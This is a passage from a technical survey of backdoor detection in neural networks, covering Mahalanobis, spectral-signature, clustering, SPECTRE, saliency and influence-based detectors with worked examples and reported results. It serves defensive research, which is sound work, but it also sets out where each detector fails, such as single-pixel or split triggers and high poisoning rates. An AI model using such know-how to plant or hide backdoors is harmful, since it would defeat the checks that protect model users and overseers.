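Here σ is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest. The method reports a backdoor if Z is greater than 3. It needs no images and takes about a minute per model.

The detector easily caught WaNet and BPP, two attacks with barely visible triggers, but failed completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. The layer-by-layer results suggest that information about a patch may reach the classification token late, so the early layers do not have to write in the target class's direction.

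Patches can also be hard to find in the weights of convolutional networks. Tajalli and colleagues estimated from the weights alone how strongly each channel can influence later layers, and took the highest value in each network. On CIFAR-10, the highest value was 6.59 for BadNets with 5% poisoning and 6.09 for a clean network. On CIFAR-100, BadNets had a lower value than the clean network, 4.64 compared with 4.92. An attack that inserts its backdoor by directly editing the weights had a value over 17 on both datasets. The BadNets patch had a large effect on activations in the same models, but one can see this only by running a triggered image through the network, as a mechanistic anomaly detector does.

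Some methods have the opposite weakness and work well only on patches. Karayalçin and colleagues note this about two defences for vision transformers that look for unusual patterns in how tokens exchange information. Even measures based on activations do not always rank patches as the easiest. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found a silhouette score of 0.263 for BadNets and 0.433 for Blended, although both attacks had an ASR of about 99% or more. A second measure, which compares the two groups along the directions that best separate them, put BadNets slightly ahead of Blended.

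## Running a detector on activations

A patch shifts activations far and consistently, so a detector can work by measuring how far an image's activations lie from those of trusted images, without any account of how the network reaches its answer. Some alignment researchers therefore consider triggered inputs fairly easy to catch, since even a baseline that fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations and flags improbable inputs tends to work.

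### From trusted images to a score

The builder chooses a layer, runs n trusted images through the model, and records the layer's activations for each image as a list of d numbers, hᵢ. The next step is to calculate their mean μ and covariance C:

μ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

C = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The covariance records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. A new image with activations h gets the score

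s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides the squared deviation in each direction by the normal variance in that direction. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.09 where it is 10. Ranking images by this score is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C.

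A detector in use needs a threshold, but a benchmark that reports AUROC doesn't, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. People usually set the threshold by scoring trusted images held out from fitting and taking, say, the 99th percentile of their scores. The detector then flags about 1% of normal inputs.

### An idealised example

Suppose d is 512, the number of features that a standard 18-layer residual network passes to its final layer. Assume clean activations follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean and covariance the builder knows exactly. After rescaling, the 512 directions are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score of a clean image is then a sum of 512 squared standard normal variables. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the score has mean 512, variance 1,024 and standard deviation 32.

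If the trigger shifts every image's activations by δ = 14.1 standard deviations in one direction and changes nothing else, the squared activation in that direction averages 1 + δ² instead of 1. This adds about 200 to the mean score, bringing it to 712. The score's variance rises by 4δ², to about 1,824, so its standard deviation is about 42.7.

The AUROC depends on the difference between the scores of a random triggered image and a random clean one, which has mean 200 and variance 1,024 + 1,824 = 2,848, or a standard deviation of 53.4. Each score is a sum of many independent terms, so the difference is close to normally distributed. Writing Φ for the standard normal cumulative distribution, we get

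AUROC ≈ Φ(200/53.4) = Φ(3.75) ≈ 0.9999

A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean, at about 587, would flag roughly 1% of clean images and 99.8% of triggered ones.

Most of the variation in these scores is unrelated to the trigger, because 511 of the 512 directions contribute only noise. If the builder knew the right direction and measured only that one, the two groups would differ by 14.1 with a standard deviation of √2, a gap of 10 standard deviations instead of 3.75. Both detectors look perfect with a shift this large, but the difference matters for a weaker trigger.

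Real activations break the assumptions. They often have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so a few clean images get very high scores. A trigger does not shift every image's activations by the same amount, and may also change their spread. The builder also has to estimate the covariance, which is difficult.

### When dimensions outnumber images

A covariance matrix C estimated from n images has at most n − 1 directions with non-zero variance. If n is no larger than d, C has no inverse and the score is undefined. If n is only somewhat larger than d, the score can be computed but is distorted. With 512 Gaussian dimensions and 1,000 trusted images, the images used for the fit have an average score of 511.5, but new clean images average about 1,050. A threshold based on the scores of the images used for the fit would therefore flag nearly every clean input. With 5,000 trusted images, the average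 for new clean images falls to about 571.

A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simple one that has the same variance in every direction:

C_α = (1 − α)C + αvI

Here v is the average variance of the activations, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the builder chooses. Shrinkage raises the smallest variances, which ensures that C_α has an inverse and keeps tiny random deviations from dominating the score.

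Another remedy is to discard the directions in which trusted activations vary little or not at all, but this can also discard the directions that reveal the trigger. Suppose a neuron has zero activation on every trusted image and fires only when the patch is present, as some neurons in the BadNets traffic-sign network seemed to do. Its variance on trusted images is zero, so a detector that keeps only directions with non-zero variance ignores it. With shrinkage (α = 0.01, v = 1), the neuron gets a variance of 0.01, and an activation of 1 adds 100 to the score. In EleutherAI's language model experiments, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the top principal components, the directions of greatest variance, lowered the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.80.

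### Choosing layers and classes

Later layers are usually the better choice for image classifiers, although the evidence comes from only a few networks. Tran and colleagues could remove a backdoor using many of the later layers of a residual network. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) reports better results on MNIST with the last hidden layer alone than with that layer and earlier ones combined.

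Tran and colleagues reported results for the second-to-last residual unit because, on average, it let them remove the most poisoned images. They could choose it this way only because they had planted the backdoors and knew which images were poisoned. Someone who tries ten layers and reports the best AUROC has used the anomaly labels, even if the detector doesn't use them. It is fairer to fix the layer in advance, choose it on a different attack, or combine all the layers.

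EleutherAI took the last option, calculating a separate mean and covariance for each layer and then combining the scores. Raw scores from layers of different widths are not comparable, because clean images score about 2,048 on a layer with 2,048 dimensions. One solution is to standardize each layer's scores using their mean and standard deviation on held-out trusted images, then average across layers. Taking the maximum instead preserves a strong signal that appears in only one layer, but also that layer's false alarms.

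The builder must also decide whether to fit one Gaussian to all trusted images or one to each class. In the late layers of a classifier, airplanes and frogs form separate clusters, and a single Gaussian has to be broad enough to cover all the classes. A triggered frog that falls between the clusters may therefore look ordinary. Comparing each image only with trusted images of the class the model predicts avoids this, because a triggered frog classified as an airplane is then compared with real airplanes. However, a clean frog that the model mistakes for an airplane may also get a high anomaly score.

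Fitting a separate Gaussian to each class also takes more data. With 5,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images, each class has about 500, too few to estimate a 512-dimensional covariance without shrinkage. A compromise is to give each class its own mean but share one covariance, calculated from each image's deviation from its class mean.

### Why a shared patch stands out in a batch

A batch of untrusted inputs can reveal the direction that the Mahalanobis detector lacks. Suppose that a share ε of the images in a batch carries the trigger, and that the trigger moves the average activations by a vector Δ. If the clean and triggered images have the same covariance C, the covariance of the mixture is

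C + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The shared shift Δ therefore adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along its direction, where ε is the share of triggered images. In the idealised example, where ‖Δ‖² is 200, a 5% share adds 9.5 to a variance that would otherwise be 1, so the trigger's direction has by far the largest variance in the batch. If each anomalous image moved in its own direction instead, the same total variance would be spread over hundreds of directions and none would stand out.

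Tran and colleagues built their spectral signatures method on this effect. They designed it to clean a poisoned training set, so it needs no trusted images. Within each class, the method scores each image by the squared distance of its activations from the class mean, measured along the direction in which the activations vary most. It removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks could be poisoned, and the defender trains a new network on the rest.

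They proved that this works when the squared distance between the clean and poisoned means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. Some threshold then has less than a share ε of the clean images above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned images below it. At ε = 5% the two means must be about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ, so a rarer trigger needs a larger gap to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also succeed with smaller gaps.

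The CIFAR-10 tests used 250 or 500 poisoned images, added to a target class of 5,000, or only about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. With 500, the method left at most 7 poisoned images in any of the listed residual-network runs. With 250, it usually left none or one, but in the worst case it left 57. The backdoor in that case had an attack success rate of only 74%, so the network had not learned it very well. These results don't count the clean images that the method discards. To remove 500 poisoned images, it discards 750 images, of which at least 250 are clean.

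Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and poisoned it with pictures of cars. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs, even though the greater variation within the merged class could have hidden the trigger.

### Splitting a class into two clusters

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering method takes the last hidden layer's activations for all the images in a class, reduces them to 10 dimensions, and splits them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Poisoned images resemble one another inside the network, so they should form one of the groups, but a single triggered image could not form a cluster.

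But k-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to decide whether one of them is poisoned:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, whereas a poisoned class split according to the share of poisoned images.
- **Silhouette score.** This was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually at least 0.15 for poisoned ones, although two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.
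- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect group and uses it to classify that group. Poisoned images mostly go back to their original class. The ratio of images that keep their label to images that go to the most common other class was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

When 10% of each MNIST class had a pattern in the bottom right corner, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned images caught with the share of flagged images that are poisoned, was 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels gave an accuracy of 58.6% and an F1 score of 15.8%. On traffic signs with a picture of a Post-it note, activation clustering made no errors when 15% or 33% of the class was poisoned. At 10% or less, the researchers could not get the network to learn the backdoor.

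*NCCR* (2025) reports detection scores for activation clustering of 0.9915 against BadNets on CIFAR-10 and 0.9991 on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, both with a 34-layer network. But a smaller trigger can defeat the method. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the clusters separate poorly when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel.

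### When the trigger is not the widest direction

Spectral signatures fail if images vary more along some other direction than along the trigger's. In the idealised example, the trigger raises the variance along its direction to 10.5. If clean airplanes had a variance of 20 along another direction, perhaps because their backgrounds differ, the method would score images along that direction and miss the trigger.

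Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this often happens in practice. They solve it by first rescaling the activations so that clean images have the same variance in every direction, a step called whitening. The trigger's direction then stands out even if the activations originally varied little along it.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean images, which a defender who has only a poisoned training set cannot measure directly. If the defender used the covariance of the whole set instead, the trigger would stand out much less. In the example with 5% triggered images, its shift would fall by a factor of √10.5, from 14.1 to about 4.4 standard deviations. Triggers in a trusted set greatly weaken a Mahalanobis detector for the same reason. If 5% of the trusted images in the example carried the trigger, the AUROC would drop from 0.9999 to about 0.65.

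SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which gives nearly the right mean and covariance even when a small share ε of the data is corrupt. In d dimensions, such estimators need a number of samples proportional to d²/ε². Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 dimensions and only about 5,000 images per class, so they first reduced the activations to k dimensions. No fixed k worked for every attack. With k = 100, the method removed 87% of the poisoned images on average but only 4% in the worst case. With k chosen separately for each attack, by a rule that needs no labels, it removed 98% on average and 87% in the worst case.

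After whitening, SPECTRE gives each image a quantum entropy (QUE) score. If h̃ is the whitened activation vector and C̃ the covariance of all the whitened data, the score is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(C̃ − I) / (‖C̃‖ − 1))

Here ‖C̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries, and α is a setting unrelated to the shrinkage parameter above. With α = 0, Q is the identity matrix and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by k. As α grows, the score puts more weight on the directions with the most variance, until only the top one counts. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. In one test with 500 poisoned images, α = 4 missed none, α = 0 missed 3, and using only the top direction missed 118.

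They then compared the three batch methods on CIFAR-10, with a single coloured pixel as the trigger and pictures of trucks labelled "deer". The table shows the ASR after they removed the suspect images and trained a new network:

| Poisoned images | Approximate share of training set | ASR with no defence | After spectral signatures | After activation clustering | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
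| 500 | 1% | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 0.25% | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older methods made the backdoor stronger because they removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. Much of SPECTRE's advantage comes from whitening. It caught 249 of 250 poisoned images, but only 203 when it used an ordinary covariance estimate and 131 without whitening.

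Spectral signatures performed much worse at 250 images than Tran and colleagues usually found with the same number. The trigger, the pair of classes and the layer may all affect the result. A single success or failure at a low poisoning rate is therefore weak evidence about the method.

Hayase and colleagues also deliberately weakened the shared signal. They divided the poisoned images into two or three groups, gave each group a different pixel, and used all the pixels together at test time. With 500 poisoned images in two groups, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 91.4% after the spectral signatures defense, but zero after SPECTRE.

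In mechanistic anomaly detection, the builder can measure the clean covariance directly from the trusted set, so the robust estimator is unnecessary. EleutherAI's best offline detector whitens the untrusted batch with the trusted covariance and then calculates a QUE score. It reached an AUROC of about 1 on all but three of the language datasets.

### When the triggered images are no longer a minority

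A higher poisoning rate gives the batch methods more examples of the trigger, but it can also make them fail. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested both older methods on a white three-by-three square near the bottom right corner. The experiments used a small residual network, with five training runs at each poisoning rate. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays with two classes. The ASR was between 92% and 100% throughout.

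If the target class originally makes up a share q of the data and the poisoning rate is p, poisoned images make up p/(q + p) of the class after poisoning. At p = 10% on CIFAR-10, this is half the class. The fifth column of the table below follows from how the AUROC was calculated and is not from Tamang.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | AUROC of spectral signatures | Highest possible AUROC | Poisoned images flagged by clustering |
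|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% |

Tamang replaced each spectral score with the image's rank within its class and then pooled the classes. Every class has a top-ranked tenth, including the classes with no poisoned images, so even a perfect ranking within the target class gives an AUROC below 1.0. On PneumoniaMNIST, the results almost equal this maximum, so the method separated poisoned from clean images in the target class nearly perfectly, and the apparent decline comes from the calculation. On CIFAR-10, comparing poisoned images only with clean images of the target class would give an AUROC of roughly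 0.97, 0.94 and 0.58 at the three rates.

The failure at 10% is therefore real. Tamang tentatively attributes the clustering failure to a rule that flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of the class. The paper does not explain why the spectral method fails, but the method's formula suggests a reason. The overall mean is ε‖Δ‖ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned mean. When ε is one half, these distances are equal. The score squares them, so it cannot distinguish the groups, however far apart they are.

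A training-set method such as spectral signatures can flag the wrong images when used as an offline detector. In the CIFAR-10 test set that Keenan and colleagues built, 500 images are real airplanes and 4,500 are triggered copies of other images. If the backdoor works, about 90% of the images that the model labels "airplane" carry the trigger. Spectral signatures would then score the real airplanes as outliers and could get an AUROC well below 0.5. Measuring distances from the trusted mean instead of the batch mean prevents this.

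Clustering can also raise false alarms when there is no backdoor. Tamang trained five networks on clean CIFAR-10 data. The method flagged about 3% of the images for two of the networks and none for the other three. The cause is unknown.

### Low poisoning rates and single inputs

A low poisoning rate makes it hard to find triggered images in the training set, but it does not necessarily make a triggered input look more normal. In the October 2026 measurements by Tajalli and colleagues, BadNets had an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 at both 5% and 0.3% poisoning. The silhouette score, calculated on the poisoned training data, fell from 0.507 to 0.355 at the lower rate. But the distance between the activations of clean and triggered test images, measured along the directions that best separate them, rose from 2.01 to 2.54. This distance also rose slightly on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but it fell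 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the ASR was only 86.7% at the lower rate.

These figures measure the separation between the groups and cannot be converted into an AUROC. They also come from one training run per setting, although both measures varied by only a few percent when the researchers repeated four of the attacks with new random seeds. The figures suggest that once a network has learned a patch backdoor, each triggered image can be as unusual at 0.3% poisoning as at 5%. A Mahalanobis detector fitted to trusted images should therefore lose little performance at low poisoning rates, because it scores each input separately and does not need to find the poisoned images in the training set.

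## Running a detector on attributions

A Mahalanobis detector gives a high score to any unusual activation, whether or not it affects the label. An attribution-based detector looks for what the label depends on, which can be regions of the image, components of the network or trusted examples. There is little direct evidence of how any of these methods perform on BadNets patches.

### Finding the region that decides the label

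The simplest way to attribute an output to pixels is to take a gradient. *NeuronInspect* (2019) approximates the score f_y(X) that a network gives to class y as a linear function of the image X:

f_y(X) ≈ ω · X + b, where ω = ∂f_y/∂X

A small change to a pixel affects the score most where ω is large. Plotting ω as an image gives a saliency map. For a triggered frog that the model labels "airplane", the map for "airplane" should be brightest on the checkerboard.

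Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from a late convolutional layer. Each channel k of that layer is a grid Aᵏ that shows where in the picture a feature occurs. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score yᶜ over the grid's Z cells, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) turned these maps into a detector:

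1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keep the area where it exceeds 15% of its maximum.
2. Cut the picture into segments, classify each one, and find the two other classes that the model predicts most confidently. Subtract their Grad-CAM areas from the first area to get narrower candidates.
3. Paste each candidate region onto 100 clean images and count how many take on the suspect image's label.
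4. Fill the region with random noise, paste it onto the same images, and record the model's average confidence.
5. Flag the suspect image if these two numbers fall too far outside the range for clean images.

The noise test is needed because a large region can change labels just by covering the object. A checkerboard turns most pictures into "airplane", but noise of the same size hardly affects the model's output. A wing that fills half the picture may also change many labels, but noise covering that much of the picture would lower the model's confidence.

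Chou and colleagues first tested SentiNet on a face-recognition network with a TrojanNN trigger, a square in the bottom right corner of the image. The trigger worked on 368 of 400 images. SentiNet caught 365 of those 368 and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean images. SentiNet did worse on a traffic-sign network that Gu and colleagues had backdoored, where the trigger was a yellow flower on a stop sign. The flower worked on 134 of 145 signs. SentiNet caught 114 of those 134 and wrongly flagged 19 of the 145 clean signs.

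Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a coarse map. The layer they used had a 12-by-12 grid in the traffic-sign network and a 16-by-16 grid in the face network. The problem could be worse in a standard CIFAR-10 test, because the last convolutional layer of a PreAct-ResNet18 has only a 4-by-4 grid. Each cell corresponds to 64 pixels, and a three-by-three patch covers only nine pixels. An earlier layer would give a finer map, but its features are less closely tied to the label.

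The traffic-sign result is direct evidence on a BadNets patch, but it comes from one network and 145 signs. SentiNet also caught 98.5% of successful adversarial patches, which are stickers optimised to fool a network that has no backdoor. A positive result therefore shows that a small region controls the label, but not whether anyone trained the network to respond to it. The method took about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly to divide the image into regions.

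### When the map misses the patch

SentiNet depends on the saliency map highlighting the right region. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven saliency methods on 36 ImageNet models they had backdoored by poisoning, as in BadNets. For each triggered image, they drew a box around the highlighted area and compared it with the true position of the patch. They measured overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. They also replaced the pixels in the highlighted box with those of the original image and counted how often the model then predicted the correct label.

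In the 18 models with a single target class, Grad-CAM's average overlap ranged from 0.02 to 0.74. A low overlap can mean two different things:

| Model and patch | Overlap | Correct label restored |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 20-by-20 patch in the corner | 0.16 | 100% |
| VGG-16, 40-by-40 patch in the corner | 0.17 | 13% |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM highlighted the whole patch and much of the surrounding image. On VGG-16, it highlighted only a small area inside the patch, and the remaining pixels still caused the false label.

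These figures measure how well the maps locate a patch, so they can't be converted into detection rates. Detection may also work with a less accurate map than repair requires. If a fragment of the patch is enough to trigger the backdoor, SentiNet could paste that fragment onto clean images and their labels would still change.

The most reliable method for restoring labels was LIME, which classifies many altered copies of an image and fits a simple linear model to the results. It had the best restoration rate on 22 of the 36 models. But Lin and colleagues found that LIME and the other methods that use altered copies take much longer than gradient-based methods.

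### Attention maps in vision transformers

The patch seems easier to find in vision transformers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) computed a map called GradRollout by multiplying the network's attention weights by the gradients of the predicted class's score. They then placed a black square the size of the trigger on the image at the map's brightest point and classified the image again.

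This defence lowered the attack success rate on ViT-Base, a transformer, from 61.4% to 16.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 79.0% to 76.9%. It did not help on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using a saliency map suited to that architecture. The attack success rate there went from 34.8% to 37.2%. The supplement to a later paper, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), reports that the covered area's average overlap with the trigger was 0.47 for ViT-Base and 0.039 for ResNet-50.

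One could turn this repair into a detector by flagging every image whose label changes when the square is added. But covering the most important part of a clean image can also change its label. On CaiT, another transformer, the black square lowered clean accuracy from 85.3% to 74.2%, so the detector would flag at least 11% of clean images. The defender also needs to know roughly how large the trigger is.

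Subramanya and colleagues trained a ViT-Base with a BadNets backdoor (69.6% attack success rate), but they tested locating and blocking the trigger on a different attack. In that attack, the poisoned training images have correct labels and no visible patch. The attacker alters them slightly so that the network represents them like triggered images, and the patch appears only at test time. A BadNets patch might be easier to locate, since it is present throughout training, but these experiments don't test that.

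*Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) proposes dropping some of the squares into which a transformer divides the image, or shuffling them. It reports that dropping squares detects patch triggers and that shuffling them works against triggers blended into the whole picture. A patch lies within one or a few squares, so dropping those squares removes the cause of the label. Blended triggers are spread faintly over the whole image, so they can't be removed this way. Karayalçin and colleagues describe this defence and the attention-based one as working well only on patches, which conflicts with the paper's result on blended triggers but doesn't affect a patch-trigger test.

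### Estimating what each component contributes

A detector can also ask which parts of the network produced the output. The direct way to find out is to replace one component's activation with a typical value, run the rest of the network and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single gradient calculation:

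eₖ ≈ (āₖ − aₖ) · ∂S/∂aₖ

Here aₖ is the activation of component k, āₖ is its replacement and S is the output. If the component has several activations, the products are added. EleutherAI used this method on language models, with attention heads as the components. In one version, each head's replacement was its mean activation. S was the difference between two logits, the scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities. The detector then treats the list of effects like a list of activations, for example by measuring its Mahalanobis distance from the effects on trusted inputs.

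Consider a network that tells airplanes from frogs using only two components. One responds to wings with activation a, and the other responds to the checkerboard with activation b. The output is

S = 2a + 5b − 3

and the network answers "airplane" when S is positive. The trusted set contains equal numbers of clean airplanes and frogs, so the mean activations are 1.5 for wings and 0 for the checkerboard:

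| Image | a | b | S | Effect of replacing a | Effect of replacing b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean airplane | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Clean frog | 0 | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Triggered frog | 0 | 2 | 7 | +3 | −10 |

The −10 means that replacing the checkerboard component's activation would lower S from 7 to −3 and change the answer back to "frog". Suppose b varies independently of a on trusted images, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its effect then has a standard deviation of 0.5. The triggered frog's effect of −10 is 20 standard deviations from the trusted mean, which adds 400 to the image's squared Mahalanobis distance.

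An activation-based detector would do equally well here, because an activation of 2 is also 20 standard deviations from the mean. The gradients in this example are the same for every image, so each effect is a rescaled activation, and rescaling doesn't change a Mahalanobis distance. Attributions provide extra information when the gradients vary between images. Suppose a clean photograph of a chessboard also raises b to 2, but a later layer blocks the signal, so the gradient is zero. The activation-based detector still adds 400 to the score, while the attribution-based detector adds nothing, which is correct because the checkerboard component had no influence on the answer.

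Attribution can also help when a component has many activations, because the effect keeps only what matters for the output. But attribution can hide an anomaly if one activation raises S and another lowers it by the same amount.

The estimate is poor where the output levels off. If S were the probability of "airplane" instead of the logit difference, the triggered frog would have a probability of 0.999 and a gradient close to zero. Attribution patching would estimate that replacing b lowers the probability by about 0.009, but the true fall is about 0.95. This is a good reason to use the logit difference for S.

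EleutherAI didn't test this detector on backdoored image classifiers, so there is no direct evidence of how well it detects BadNets patches. On the group's language models, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an online AUROC of 0.805 with attributions and 0.871 with activations. In a small experiment on adversarial images, the accuracy of the attribution version depended heavily on the layer.

The method should work better on a patch backdoor if a few channels respond to the trigger and strongly affect the label, as in the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues. The experimenter still has to choose components that include the mechanism. When EleutherAI looked for the part of its language models that switched between the two ways of answering, it found an important connection between two layers with no attention heads, so patching attention heads could not have found it.

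### Comparing how losses move

Keenan and colleagues attribute an output to trusted examples. Their method builds on influence functions, which researchers normally use to estimate how a training example affects a prediction. If two images depend on the same features, changing the weights behind those features should affect the model's answers on both. So when the model recognises an airplane by its wings, small weight changes should affect its answer much as they affect its answers on other airplanes. The effect should be different for a frog that the model calls "airplane" because of a checkerboard.

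The method measures each response as a loss, which is low when the model gives a label high probability. The defender doesn't know the true labels of the test images, so the method uses the model's original answer as the label. For the triggered frog, the loss rises when the model becomes less sure of "airplane".

The weights start at their trained values w\* and take a random walk nearby:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2)[(nβ/m)∇L_B(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w\*)] + √ε ηₜ

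The gradient term pulls the weights towards a low loss L_B on a batch of m images, drawn from n clean images that are separate from the trusted set. The γ term pulls the weights back towards w\*, and the last term adds random noise ηₜ. The step size is ε, and β sets how strongly the clean images constrain the weights. In the image experiments, Keenan and colleagues took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250. At each step, they recorded the loss on every trusted and every test image.

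An invented example with only five steps shows the idea:

| Image | Loss at each step | Correlation with trusted airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 1 |
| Clean airplane | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Triggered frog | 0.4, 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.13 |

The general form of the score for a test image x is

Det(x) = Agg_z Cov_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where z runs over the trusted images, ℓ is the loss, ŷ is the model's original answer for x, and Agg combines the covariances into one number. A low score indicates an anomaly, so one has to reverse the sign before calculating an AUROC.

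Keenan and colleagues usually replace the covariance with the Pearson correlation, because the losses of anomalous images tend to vary more and can distort the covariance. The simplest way to combine the correlations is to average them over all trusted images. For image classifiers, they also average within each class and take the highest average, since a clean airplane image only has to correlate with other airplane images.

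Another version uses the concordance correlation, which also falls when two losses differ in their mean or spread. For example, if one loss is always twice another, and the smaller loss has a mean and standard deviation of 1, their Pearson correlation is 1 but their concordance correlation is only 0.67. This can help because backdoored images tend to have a higher mean loss during the walk. Weight changes may disrupt the backdoor more easily than normal features, which would explain the higher loss.

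### The argument from flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a backdoor should show up in this way. A small step in weight space changes the loss on trusted images a lot along some directions, called sharp, and very little along others, called flat. They argue that a backdoor must depend mainly on flat directions because it has to leave clean accuracy intact.

For small changes, the covariance between the losses of two images is approximately

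Cov ≈ Σᵢ σᵢgᵢg′ᵢ, with σᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ)

Here gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the gradients of the two losses along direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss along that direction, which is large in sharp directions. If a clean image has gradients only in sharp directions and a triggered image has gradients only in flat ones, every product gᵢg′ᵢ is zero, so the losses are uncorrelated.

Real gradients overlap, but the correlation can still be low. Suppose there is one sharp direction with σ = 0.001 and one flat direction with σ = 0.1. A trusted image and a clean test image both have a gradient of 10 along the sharp direction and 0.1 along the flat one, while a triggered image has gradients of 1 and 10. The covariance with the trusted image is 0.101 for the clean image and 0.110 for the triggered one, so ranking by covariance would make the triggered image look more similar to the trusted image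 than the clean one does. The correlation is 1 for the clean image and 0.11 for the triggered one. The triggered image's loss varies so much along the flat direction that even a slight overlap there produces a large covariance.

The argument has several weak points. The formula treats the sampled weights as a Gaussian cloud around w\*, which Keenan and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly valid for neural networks. They checked the other assumptions only on a network of about 12,500 weights that classified shrunken MNIST digits, and the trigger was random noise blended into the whole image. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradients for clean images, but it took the 1,605 sharpest to contain 90% for triggered images. This supports the claim about flat directions, but the network learned the backdoor after it had learned the digits, whereas in a standard patch-trigger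 experiment it learns both together.

The predicted gap between clean and triggered images was also narrow in this small network. Keenan and colleagues derived a number that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and found a value of 1.15. This number is the square of the ratio of the clean images' correlation with trusted images to the triggered images' correlation with them, so the clean correlation was only about 7% higher. The real gap was probably wider, because the calculation assumes that all gradients point the same way, and the triggered images' measured gradients agreed less with the trusted ones.

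A triggered frog and a real airplane have more in common than the argument suggests, because both get the label "airplane", so a change that makes the model favour "airplane" in general affects both losses. Keenan and colleagues deal with this in the offline version of their detector by treating images with the same predicted label as infinitely far apart. For every other pair of images, the distance is 1 minus their correlation. The detector then uses UMAP, a method that places similar items close together on a low-dimensional map, and scores each test image by its average distance from the ten nearest trusted images.

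### Results on an optimised patch

Keenan and colleagues have no results on BadNets, so the closest test is TrojanNN, with its optimised patch. The table gives the defence effectiveness rate (DER) at 5% poisoning, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | Average correlation | Best class, concordance | Best class, Pearson | Offline | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.975 |
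| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.965 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| GTSRB | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.837 | 0.981 | 0.906 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

STRIP is a much simpler detector from 2019. It blends the test image with each of 100 clean images and measures how much the predicted label varies across the blends. A patch tends to survive the blending, so the model gives nearly all blends of a triggered image the target label.

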